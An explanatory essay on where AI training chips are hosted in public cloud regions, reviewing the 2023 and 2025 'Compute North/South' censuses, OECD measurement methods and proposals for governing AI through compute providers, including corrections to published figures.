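# Compute North and Compute South: where AI training hardware sits and which states can govern AI through it

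## What is AI compute, and how could a government regulate AI through it?

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, or the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means governing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting that power. The approach is appealing because the largest models are trained in data centres full of specialised chips, and every data centre is located in some country. Most countries host no such data centres run by the big cloud companies. In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where six of those companies rent out AI chips. They sorted countries into a Compute North, whose chips suit training advanced models, a Compute South, whose chips suit only running finished models, and a Compute Desert, which has neither kind of chip. If governments regulate AI through data centres, a country's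 category could affect how much say it has.

These chips are accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

Accelerators are used for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a request. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference uses most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects company estimates from around 2021. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload, and Google put it at 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning. Training normally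 needs thousands of chips connected in one place, while inference can run on smaller groups of older chips. For services such as voice assistants, it helps if those chips are near the user.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues identify three kinds of organisation that supply compute on a large scale. Governments have funded scientific supercomputers since the 1960s, mainly for academic and military users. According to a 2023 OECD count, China had 32 per cent of the machines on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, the United States 25 per cent and the European Union 21 per cent, but few were built with AI training in mind. Companies such as Meta own private clusters, which they use for their own models or rent to another firm. Public cloud providers are commercial firms that rent computing on demand to any customer. The largest, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google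 in the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China.

These categories overlap. A company can build a cluster for itself and open it to cloud customers once its own demand has fallen. The public cloud is still the easiest of the three to map, because customers have to choose a cloud region, which determines the country their work runs in. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city.

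### Why compute and not data or algorithms

To build a model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs. They rated compute high on all four properties they considered, and rated none of the other inputs high on any.

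Inspectors can detect large clusters of AI chips. A system of eight H100 chips (Nvidia's leading accelerator in 2023) draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs building permits and a large grid connection, and it is visible in satellite images. An owner could still hide the machines underground or inside another industrial plant, at some cost, and a regulator who finds the building still doesn't know what is running in it.

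Whoever holds the chips can also keep others from using them. Two users cannot use the same computing power at once, and the owner can always cut the network connection. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a published method can easily copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

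Compute is also countable. Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each one sustains per second, times the seconds they run. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^26 operations after about 145 days. Cloud companies already have most of these figures because they bill by the chip-hour.

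The last property is that the supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

Someone at the data centre can find a cluster, switch it off and meter it, which favours whichever state has power over the data centre. The last property, a concentrated supply chain, instead favours the states where the chip designers and toolmakers have their headquarters, wherever the chips end up. The case for governance by host states is therefore weaker than the case for compute governance in general, because it rests on only some of these properties.

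Most industries face rules on how their products are used, but Sastry and colleagues argue for intervening when an AI model is trained, because a finished model is too easy to copy. A copy runs on a small amount of hardware, thieves can steal the file that contains it, and a regulator could never find every machine running it. Training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) is harder to hide, and increasingly so. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and building larger clusters.

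The same paper also describes weaknesses in this argument. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some specialised models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous even when trained with too little compute for any data-centre rule to catch.

### Visibility, allocation, enforcement

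Sastry and colleagues group the uses of compute under three headings. They were describing options, and they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. A government can gain it by requiring companies to report, as the United States did for a time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners also had to report the existence and location of any cluster in a single data centre that could exceed 10^20 operations a second and had sufficiently fast networking. (Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws, including the European Union's AI Act, still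 use compute thresholds to trigger legal duties.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Some governments pay for access: the American National AI Research Resource and its British counterpart give academics and others computing time they could not afford at market prices. Governments can also restrict access, as the United States has done since October 2022 by limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Those controls have been amended many times and are still in force in late 2026.

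Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. One proposal would build the limit into the hardware. Chips within an approved group would exchange data at full speed, but their links to chips outside the group would be too slow for anyone to assemble thousands of them into a training cluster. Sastry and colleagues called such ideas highly speculative, but noted that a limit in hardware continues to work wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. If such limits ever worked, the state with authority over the chip designer could have them set at the factory, and it would matter less which state hosted the data centre.

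### The cloud provider as intermediary

Most governments have no staff who could tell what a running cluster is doing. Cloud companies have such staff and already collect much of the relevant data for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes using these companies as intermediaries, much as governments use airlines to check passengers and banks to detect money laundering. It gives cloud providers four roles and examines whether existing technology is adequate for each.

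The provider would secure the systems to protect models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues judged that good providers could stop opportunistic attackers, but not expert and well-funded ones. The provider would also keep records of who used how much compute, which providers largely did already.

A compute provider would also verify what customers claim, though it can check only some of those claims. It can estimate how many operations a job consumed, and can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference without reading the customer's code. Network traffic is one clue, because a cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet all day, whereas a training cluster mostly reads from nearby storage. Unless it inspected code and data directly, a provider in 2024 could not confirm which data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

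Finally, the provider would enforce rules by refusing or withdrawing service. Closing an account is easy, but with the techniques of the time, a provider could not block one specific model and leave the customer's other work running unless it inspected the customer's workloads.

Regulation through compute providers works best when it is coarse. A provider can report how much compute a company used and whether it was probably for training, and it can cut the company off. This is enough to enforce a compute threshold. A state that wanted to control the content of training data or the behaviour of the finished model would also need the right to inspect the developer's files.

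Heim and colleagues wanted standard reporting across the industry because a developer might split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. They also worried that a developer might move to a country with weaker oversight, and concluded that the scheme depends on adoption by many states. They left the questions of international law to others. They wanted the scheme to cover companies that train on their own clusters as well, since otherwise a firm could avoid the checks by declaring that it has no customer.

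### Know-your-customer checks

None of this works if the provider doesn't know who its customer is. In 2023 no American law required cloud companies to identify customers before renting them advanced chips, and a Chinese firm that could not legally import a chip could use the same chip remotely. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adopting know-your-customer rules from banking, which require a business to verify a client's identity before serving them.

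In their version, the duty would begin at a set amount of computation, at first roughly what it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Providers would track each customer's total use and start the checks before the customer reached that threshold. They would confirm the company's registration, directors and ultimate owners, ask in broad terms what the compute was for, keep records, and report to the government any customer who fitted an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They pointed out that a provider can end remote access at any time, while an exported chip can't be taken back.

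Bank reporting rules have a mixed record. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers then learned to split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could similarly split a training project to avoid being reported, and antitrust law might restrict compute providers from sharing information about suspicious customers. But very few customers buy compute on the scale of GPT-4 compared with the number of people who have bank accounts, so the checks should be far cheaper and evaders easier to spot.

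The United States began to put this idea into policy. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require them. The department had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked a year later.

### Territory and nationality

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what is physically within its borders. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. When a company from one country owns a data centre in another, the host country has territorial jurisdiction over the data centre and the company's home country has nationality jurisdiction over the company.

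Lehdonvirta and colleagues build on the first of these. They argue that territorial jurisdiction is the easiest kind to enforce and that every state has it, whatever its size. A law aimed at computers in another country, they say, can be hard to apply and may provoke other states' objections. On this view, the state that hosts a data centre can most easily enforce rules there. It could, for example, require an audit of data and algorithms before a training run begins in a local cloud region.

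Some governments already use modest rules of this type to collect information from data centres in their territory. Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. The European Union requires energy reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, although it did not design these reports to control AI.

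The proposals of 2023 and 2024 fit the premise less well. Heim and colleagues deliberately targeted the legal entity that owns and runs the data centres rather than the sites, and Egan and Heim relied on the leading cloud companies being subject to American law. Both papers were written largely with the United States in mind, where the distinction between company and site seldom matters because the companies and many of their data centres are in the same country. It matters nearly everywhere else, because all six providers in the 2024 map are American or Chinese. Any other government that applied a rule at one of their data centres would be applying it to a foreign company.

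## Which countries hosted training compute in the first census?

### How the researchers counted

In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud to list every cloud region the six companies offered. For each region they noted the country and which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. A year later, at an AI ethics conference in San Jose, they presented the results as the first attempt to map the world's public cloud GPUs.

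The census was limited to public cloud for two reasons, although this leaves out a good deal. Much of the training of frontier models happens at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, either for these companies or for partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies in the census also have few large rivals. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025), a later article on the same companies, puts the American three at roughly 70 per cent of the world market and the Chinese three at much of the remaining 30.

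Three of the five chips are successive flagship models. The authors date the V100 to 2017, the A100 to 2020 and the H100 to 2023. The A800 and H800 are versions that Nvidia introduced for China to stay within American export limits, until the United States extended the limits to cover them too. None of the six companies offered an A800 or an H800 anywhere, so in practice the results rest on the V100, the A100 and the H100. (A zero in this census means that no company listed the chip for rent. A company that owned A800s and kept them for its own work would produce the same zero.)

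The authors then counted the regions in each country that offered each chip. They did not know how many chips a region held, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands.

Regions also differ in size. Cloud companies divide them into availability zones, each made up of roughly one to three large data centres and their power, cooling and networking equipment. For the same month, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 526 zones: 137 in mainland China, 73 in the United States and 316 in 37 other countries. On average, a Chinese region contained 3.8 zones and an American region 2.7.

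To learn more about quantities, and to look for explanations, the authors also interviewed ten experts. Five were researchers, three worked for hyperscalers and two worked in policy. The authors found them through their own professional networks, which is a normal way to reach people in a secretive industry but gives no assurance that the ten are typical. (They write that the interviews took place between December 2023 and March 2024, though the dates they list run from October 2023 to April 2024.)

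### What they found

The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the GPUs in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101, the United States had 22, and the other 28 countries had 52 between them.

Of the 196 economies in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2024), 157 had no cloud region from any of the six companies. Among the 39 host countries, the median had three regions, of which one had GPUs and none had A100s.

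China had more GPU regions than the United States, but fewer of them offered the newer chips. Customers could rent A100s in 18 of the 22 American GPU regions, but in only 9 of the 27 Chinese ones. The older V100 was the most common GPU in China, available in 19 regions. H100s were available in nine regions worldwide, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. American export rules had kept the H100 out of China since its launch.

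Whether China or the United States ranked first depends on the measure. China had more availability zones (137 to 73) and more GPU regions (27 to 22), while the United States had more regions with A100s (18 to 9) and H100s (8 to 0). Chip type is the more informative measure for training, but none of these figures measures computing power.

Of the 52 GPU regions outside the two leading countries, 25 were in East, South and Southeast Asia (excluding mainland China), 12 in Europe (excluding Turkey) and six in Latin America. Australia and the Middle East, including Turkey and Israel, had three each, and Canada had two. Africa had one, in South Africa, and it offered only V100s. Europe had fewer than half as many GPU regions as these parts of Asia, but slightly more regions with A100s (ten against eight).

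Lehdonvirta and colleagues emphasise that the United States and China together hosted almost as many GPU regions as the rest of the world, 49 against 52. They count Hong Kong separately from China because it has a partly separate legal system and the cloud companies list it apart from the mainland. Three of Hong Kong's six regions had GPUs, and adding those three to China's total reverses the result, with 52 GPU regions in the two countries and 49 everywhere else. Counting Hong Kong separately makes sense for a study of jurisdiction if its government can set its own rules for data centres, but it would make less sense for a study of how much hardware Beijing could control.

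### Sorting countries into North, South and Desert

The census sorted countries by the best chip available in any cloud region on their territory. A country with at least one region offering A100s or H100s belongs to the Compute North. A country whose GPU regions offer only V100s belongs to the Compute South. A country with no GPU region is in the Compute Desert, even if it has other cloud regions.

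The Netherlands had four cloud regions. Two offered both A100s and V100s, and one of those also offered H100s, so the Netherlands is in the North. India had nine regions, of which two offered V100s and one offered A100s. The single A100 region is enough to put India in the North too. Brazil had five regions, but only one had GPUs, and these were V100s, so Brazil is in the South. Switzerland is also in the South, with V100s in one of its three regions. The United Arab Emirates had three regions but no GPUs in any of them, so it is in the Desert.

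The rule classifies 17 of the 39 hosts as northern and 13 as southern. The table lists them with the number of regions that Lehdonvirta and colleagues found in each.

| Compute North | Regions with GPUs | Regions with A100s | Compute South | Regions with GPUs (all V100) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| United States | 22 | 18 | Indonesia | 2 |
| China | 27 | 9 | Mexico | 2 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | Thailand | 2 |
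| Singapore | 5 | 2 | Argentina | 1 |
| Ireland | 2 | 2 | Brazil | 1 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 2 | Chile | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | Malaysia | 1 |
| South Korea | 4 | 1 | Peru | 1 |
| Australia | 3 | 1 | Saudi Arabia | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 3 | 1 | South Africa | 1 |
| India | 3 | 1 | Switzerland | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | Taiwan | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | Turkey | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | | |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | | |
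| Italy | 1 | 1 | | |
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | | |
| **Total** | **85** | **48** | **Total** | **16** |

The remaining nine hosts had cloud regions without GPUs: Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain and the UAE. They fall in the Desert, along with all the countries that had no cloud region.

Ten of the 17 countries in Compute North qualify through a single region with A100s. If the rule required two such regions, only the United States, China, Japan, Singapore, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom would remain. Germany, France, Canada, South Korea and India would be among the ten that drop out. One company's decision about which chips to install near one city was therefore enough to determine how a large country was classified.

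The division between North and South can also seem odd for individual countries. Israel, Italy and Sweden are in the North because their single GPU regions offered A100s, while Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand are in the South despite having two regions each. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is in the South because its only region had V100s. The census is about where customers can rent chips, so its categories reflect little of a country's position in the rest of the supply chain.

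### How closely the groups follow wealth

Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that the geography of AI compute seems to reproduce familiar patterns of global inequality. Their data broadly support this conclusion, but some of the statements they base it on are wrong or depend on undefined terms.

They write that the Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and lower-income countries, but India was an exception. It was in the Compute North, and at the time of the census it was a lower-middle-income country under the World Bank's system, which sorts economies into four groups by national income per person. APHN's *2023 World Bank Income levels* (2023), a copy of the bank's list from the year before the census, puts India in the lower-middle group, and India was not among the countries the bank reported as moving when it updated its groups in July 2023. Indonesia was nearly another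 exception, because it had left the lower-middle group only that July.

The paper cites the IMF, not the World Bank, for its income groups, but its reference list has no entry for the citation. It probably refers to the classification that the IMF published in April 2024. That classification has no lower-middle-income group, only 96 "emerging market and middle-income economies", including India, and 58 "low-income developing countries". A narrower version of the claim holds on this classification. None of the 30 countries with GPU regions is a low-income developing country, so all 58 are in the Desert. Together they have about 19 per cent of the world's population and 4 per cent of its output.

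That result is striking, and it could have been stated without the error. But India is a major exception to the broader version, because it has about 18 per cent of the world's population, almost as much as the 58 low-income countries combined.

The other statements concern the Global North and the Global South, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues do not define. Apart from the United States and China, they place every Compute North country except India in the Global North, and every Compute South country except Switzerland in the Global South. Some of these placements are debatable. Singapore might belong to the Global South if the term means former colonies outside Europe and North America, but not if it is based on income. Taiwan's placement is harder to explain. The IMF lists Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan as advanced economies, but of these four, Lehdonvirta and colleagues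 place only Taiwan in the Global South.

The IMF's list of 41 advanced economies provides a test of the link with wealth that does not depend on anyone's view of these terms. Fifteen of the 17 members of the Compute North are on the list, all except China and India. Only two of the 13 members of the Compute South are on it, Switzerland and Taiwan. Membership of the Compute North is therefore strongly associated with wealth, and reclassifying Taiwan would barely change this.

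The other 24 advanced economies, including Austria, Belgium, Denmark, New Zealand and Norway, had no GPU region. The authors acknowledge that the Desert contains rich countries, and suggest that these have other means that poor countries lack, such as diplomatic influence or money to build their own machines.

The name "Compute South" is also a little misleading, because most of its members are not poor. SND's *World Bank Emerging Economies Classification as of July 2024* (2024), a copy of the list that took effect nine months after the census, classes nine of the 13 as upper-middle-income countries. China is in the same income group. The poorest countries are in the Desert, so the three categories correspond very roughly to rich, middle-income and poor, though the Desert also includes many rich countries.

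### Mistakes in the figures

Lehdonvirta and colleagues' country table gives the 27 European Union members a total of 34 cloud regions, 11 of them with GPUs. The EU countries in the table add up to only 29 regions, 9 of them with GPUs. The total for V100 regions is also too high, at nine instead of seven, but the totals for A100s and H100s are correct.

In every column, the surplus equals the combined figures for Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. These are the only European hosts outside the EU apart from the United Kingdom, so Lehdonvirta and colleagues probably added up a wider list of European countries by mistake. The accepted manuscript they deposited at Oxford has the same row, which rules out a typesetting error. The figures to use for the EU are 29 and 9.

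The paper's text has two smaller errors. It gives Latin America five GPU regions, but the table lists six, in five countries. It also describes the United States as the only country with more A100 than V100 regions, but Israel, Italy and Sweden each had one A100 region and no V100 region.

None of these mistakes moves a country from one group to another. The country rows add up to the world totals in every column, so the basic count is at least internally consistent.

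### What the census leaves out

The authors left out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators, for what they call logistical reasons. This is a large gap, because they thought TPUs probably made up a significant fraction of all AI compute, and it affects Google more than the other five companies. A country where Google rented out TPUs but nobody rented out Nvidia GPUs would appear in the Desert.

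The census also leaves out private clusters, such as the machines on which Meta trained its Llama models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that the company was investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s, none of which would count. The omission may matter for China as well. One interviewee argued that any restricted chips reaching China through unofficial imports were probably in private clusters, because a cloud company that openly offered them would risk its ability to buy other chips from Nvidia. The absence of H100s from Chinese cloud regions is therefore good evidence of what customers could rent in China, but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies had.

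The census also excludes government machines, which can leave out much of a country's hardware. Finland had one cloud region without GPUs, which places it in the Compute Desert, but it also hosts LUMI, a supercomputer owned by a group of European governments, with 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. The paper describes LUMI as a possible alternative to the commercial cloud for AI development. The census excludes it both because it is government-owned and because its chips are not Nvidia's.

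Leaving out smaller cloud companies is a less serious omission in most places, given the market shares of the six. Smaller companies could matter in countries that the six avoid. The census found no GPU regions in Russia or Iran, both under Western sanctions, but the paper limits this finding to the companies in its sample. The census would not have counted a domestic cloud company with its own GPUs in either country.

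The most important thing missing from the census is probably the number of chips in each region. Interviewees said this number varies widely between regions and companies. Some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, or that training a model above a certain size would take unreasonably long. The companies treat the figures as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees was willing or able to supply one.

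They generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more of any given chip than a region elsewhere with the same chip. Chinese regions might have more V100s to compensate for that chip's lower performance. The paper therefore concluded that counting chips would probably widen the gaps it had found.

This seems right about the American lead, though it rests on informed opinion rather than data. It is less clearly right about the line between North and South. If the one Indian or Italian region with A100s had only a few of them, counting chips might bring those countries closer to Brazil or Thailand, while putting the United States further ahead of everyone. Being in the North also doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model there, because a training run can occupy 20,000 chips for months, and a region with that many chips counts the same in the census as one with twenty.

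## What do later counts show, and which chips count as training chips?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), published in June, is a second census by the team that did the first. It uses the same method but adds three European cloud companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the six American and Chinese ones. ITPro's article on the results, *So much for data sovereignty*, reports that the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, of which 132 offered AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had accelerators suited to training, and the other nine had only accelerators suited to inference.

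On these figures, the Compute North had grown from 17 countries to 24 and the Compute South had shrunk from 13 to nine. The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22, together 57 per cent of the total. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Hawkins and colleagues included the European companies because they have some importance in their own region, where several governments want to support local providers, but did not claim that they matter much worldwide. The nine companies together account for about 70 per cent of the global market. The same researchers had elsewhere given roughly that share to the three American companies alone, so the figure evidently depends on how the market is defined. If the newer figure is right, companies outside the census have about 30 per cent, and leaving them out matters more than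 the first census suggested.

Some of these companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in AI and mainly rent out GPUs. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* calls them "neoclouds" and tracks 18 of the larger ones. Microsoft and Google are among their biggest customers. A country could therefore host a large neocloud site full of new chips used by an American hyperscaler and still be in the Compute Desert.

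### Why some reports say 32 countries

Several accounts of the 2025 census give 32 countries instead of 33, including *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Neither explains the difference.

Hong Kong is the most likely reason. The first census counted it separately from mainland China, and the second probably did the same, but many people would not call it a country. *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic of the results on the website Voronoi, has a single entry for "China/Hong Kong". Durden (2025), in *Visualizing The World's AI Compute Hubs*, used a version of the same graphic and counted 50 regions in the United States and China combined. ITPro's figures for the two countries total 48, and two regions in Hong Kong would explain the difference. Combining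 Hong Kong with China would also reduce the number of places from 33 to 32. This is only an inference, and a late correction to the paper could have had the same effect.

A mistake that matters more for compute governance is the ITU's description of its 32 countries as hosts of the computing power essential for advanced AI development. That description fits only the 24 with training compute.

### The OECD adopts the method

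The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics for its members, took up the method in October 2025. Its working paper no. 49, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), explains how to count the cloud regions of nine major providers and sort economies by the chips available in those regions. The paper's five authors include the three who wrote the censuses.

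In a post about the working paper, *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD gives three reasons the location of compute matters: faster responses for nearby users, local jobs and investment, and a government's ability to enforce rules on hardware within its jurisdiction. It also warns against treating a country's result as a measure of success, since a government might reasonably rely on compute abroad or build its own supercomputer.

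The results in that post are older than the working paper. They come from the 2023 census, which the OECD calls a pilot study, not the June 2025 census. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* states that only 13 OECD members "currently" host training compute, although that figure describes October 2023.

The number 101 in the post is confusing because two different counts happen to share it. The OECD reports 101 cloud regions in its member countries, and the first census found 101 GPU regions worldwide. The OECD's figure includes regions without GPUs but leaves out non-members such as China, India and Singapore. In the 2023 country table, the members' rows add up to 101 cloud regions, of which 52 had GPUs. The other 49 of the world's 101 GPU regions were outside the OECD.

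The same table confirms the OECD's other figures. Thirteen members hosted A100s or H100s, and four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) hosted only V100s. The other members had no GPU regions from the six companies.

### From cloud regions to availability zones

The OECD has since automated the count for its website, OECD.AI. A program queries each provider's API, the interface that customers' software uses to look up and order services. The program retrieves the provider's availability zones, the types of machine for rent in each zone and the chips in each machine. It uses only standard customer access, so the providers need not disclose anything confidential. The OECD updates the data regularly but cautions against comparing versions.

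This method covers seven providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. Baidu was in neither census. Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud were in the 2025 census but are missing here. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. Until it adds Huawei, the data will understate China's position and that of any country where Huawei is the main cloud company.

The OECD places each chip in one of four tiers. Its middle category is for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on much less data, to adapt it to a task.

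| OECD tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100, B200 and B300 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4, Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia Tesla P4 and M60 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without GPUs in a fifth category. It then calculates what share of each country's zones falls in each tier.

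These shares describe the mix of zones within a country, so a higher share does not necessarily mean more training compute. In the 2023 census, which counted regions instead of zones, Israel's only cloud region had A100s, so 100 per cent of its regions could support training. The share for the United States was lower, at 67 per cent, but 18 of its 27 regions had A100s.

The change of unit also affects comparisons between countries. A region can contain one zone or several, so a country whose regions have many zones looks larger in a count of zones than in a count of regions. The introduction to the OECD's *AI Compute* page still describes the method as a count of cloud regions, so readers may need to check which unit the figures in its data tab use.

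These details could affect how governments see their own position. The OECD designed the method partly to supply data for *The OECD.AI Index*, a measure of national AI capabilities published in February 2026.

### Why the counts do not form a time series

The later results place seven more countries in the Compute North than the results from less than two years earlier. Some countries certainly received new chips in that time, but the researchers also changed what they counted, so the difference does not show that seven countries joined.

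| | 2023 census | 2025 census | OECD.AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Six | Nine | Seven, with more planned |
| Unit | Cloud region | Cloud region | Availability zone |
| Chips | Five Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs and other accelerators, including Chinese ones | Dozens of models from many companies |
| Collection | Websites and customer interfaces | Same method as 2023 | Automated queries |

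Keegan reports that in the 2025 census, the United States and China were the only countries hosting accelerators from domestic suppliers. This shows that the census covered a wider range of chips than the first, which counted only Nvidia chips. Some of the increase from 101 regions to 132 may therefore come from hardware that was already there in 2023.

The European figures are the hardest to compare. The first census found nine GPU regions in the European Union, once its totals are corrected, and the second found 27 regions with accelerators. But the second census added three European companies, whose existing data centres would raise the total even if nobody had installed any chips since 2023.

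China's total fell from 27 GPU regions in 2023 to 22 in the second census, which adding companies or chips to the count cannot explain. Eighteen of the 27 had V100s but no A100s, so China would have lost more regions than most countries if cloud companies had begun to retire the V100, which was eight years old by 2025. The second census might also have stopped counting some old chips. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that China had less computing power in 2025.

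The counts for South America also differ. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru all hosted GPUs in 2023, but according to the 2025 paper, as quoted by ITPro, only Brazil did. The article doesn't explain the difference. In the 2023 table, each of the four countries had exactly one GPU region, which offered only V100s. This may explain the change, since one company could remove a country from the map by withdrawing one old chip model from one region.

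The result would be the same if the researchers had stopped counting V100s, provided that Brazil had received newer chips. South Africa also had only V100s in 2023 and was still on the map in 2025, so it would have needed newer chips too. The available figures fit both explanations. Under either one, Argentina, Chile and Peru lost no training compute as the first census defined it, because they had none.

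Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2026) published a dataset in the *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* that tracks the nine companies' availability zones by country for every year from 2006 to 2025. It is a better basis for a time series because the companies and the unit stay the same throughout, so it can show how the cloud spread. However, it records zones rather than chips, so it cannot show when a country first acquired training compute.

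### What makes a chip a training chip

The first census treated the V100 as an inference chip, although OpenAI had used V100s three years earlier to train GPT-3, then one of the largest language models in the world. The OECD now places the V100 in a middle category, suitable for fine-tuning but not for training. The models that people want to train have become much larger since the chip came out in 2017.

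An old chip can still perform every step of a large training run, but it takes longer. The table below shows how long 20,000 chips of each type would take to perform 10^25 and 10^26 training operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the American order of 2023 required a report at 10^26. The calculation assumes that each chip sustains 40 per cent of the maximum speed that Nvidia advertises for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

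| Chip | Advertised speed (approximate) | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | 125 | 116 | 1,157 |
| A100 | 312 | 46 | 464 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 14 | 145 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 6 | 64 |

With V100s, the larger run would take more than three years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Using eight times as many V100s would cut this to 145 days, but those 160,000 chips would draw over three times as much electricity as 20,000 H100s. The real gap is probably larger because V100s have less memory and slower connections, which make a cluster of that size unlikely to sustain 40 per cent of its maximum speed. Training GPT-3 on V100s was feasible because it needed only about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the larger amount.

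Whether a chip is suitable for training depends on the model. A government that wants to regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations should count A100s as training chips, because 20,000 of them could reach that threshold in seven weeks. For a government concerned only with the largest models, the A100 may already not qualify.

The choice of chip greatly changes which countries count as northern. The first census drew the line at the A100, which put 17 countries in the North and 13 in the South. A line at the V100 would have put all 30 countries with GPUs in the North. A line at the H100 would have left only the United States, with eight regions, and the Netherlands, with one, and moved China, Japan and the United Kingdom to the South.

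The line between the South and the Desert also depends on which chips are counted. The census did not record the T4, a cheaper Nvidia chip that the OECD rates as suitable for inference. A country whose cloud regions offered only T4s would have been in the Desert in 2023, but the OECD would now place its zones in Tier 3. Nine countries, including Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, had cloud regions but no recorded GPUs in the first census, and some of them may have offered only T4s.

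### A sensible bar for late 2026

In October 2023 the researchers counted Nvidia's newest flagship, the H100, and the previous one, the A100, as training chips, but not the V100, which was six years old. The A100 is now six years old too, and two newer flagships have followed it, the H100 and then the B200. Applying the 2023 reasoning consistently would therefore exclude the A100 and make the H100 the minimum.

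The OECD's Tier 1 is much broader. It includes the A100, as well as the A40 and L40S, which Nvidia sells for graphics as well as AI. The L40S lacks the fast direct links that connect H100s to each other, so it is poorly suited to runs that spread one model over thousands of chips. Yet a zone whose best chip is an L40S is in the same tier as a zone with B300s. The tier is therefore more useful for showing where a university or a small company could train a modest model than for showing which states could oversee the training of frontier models.

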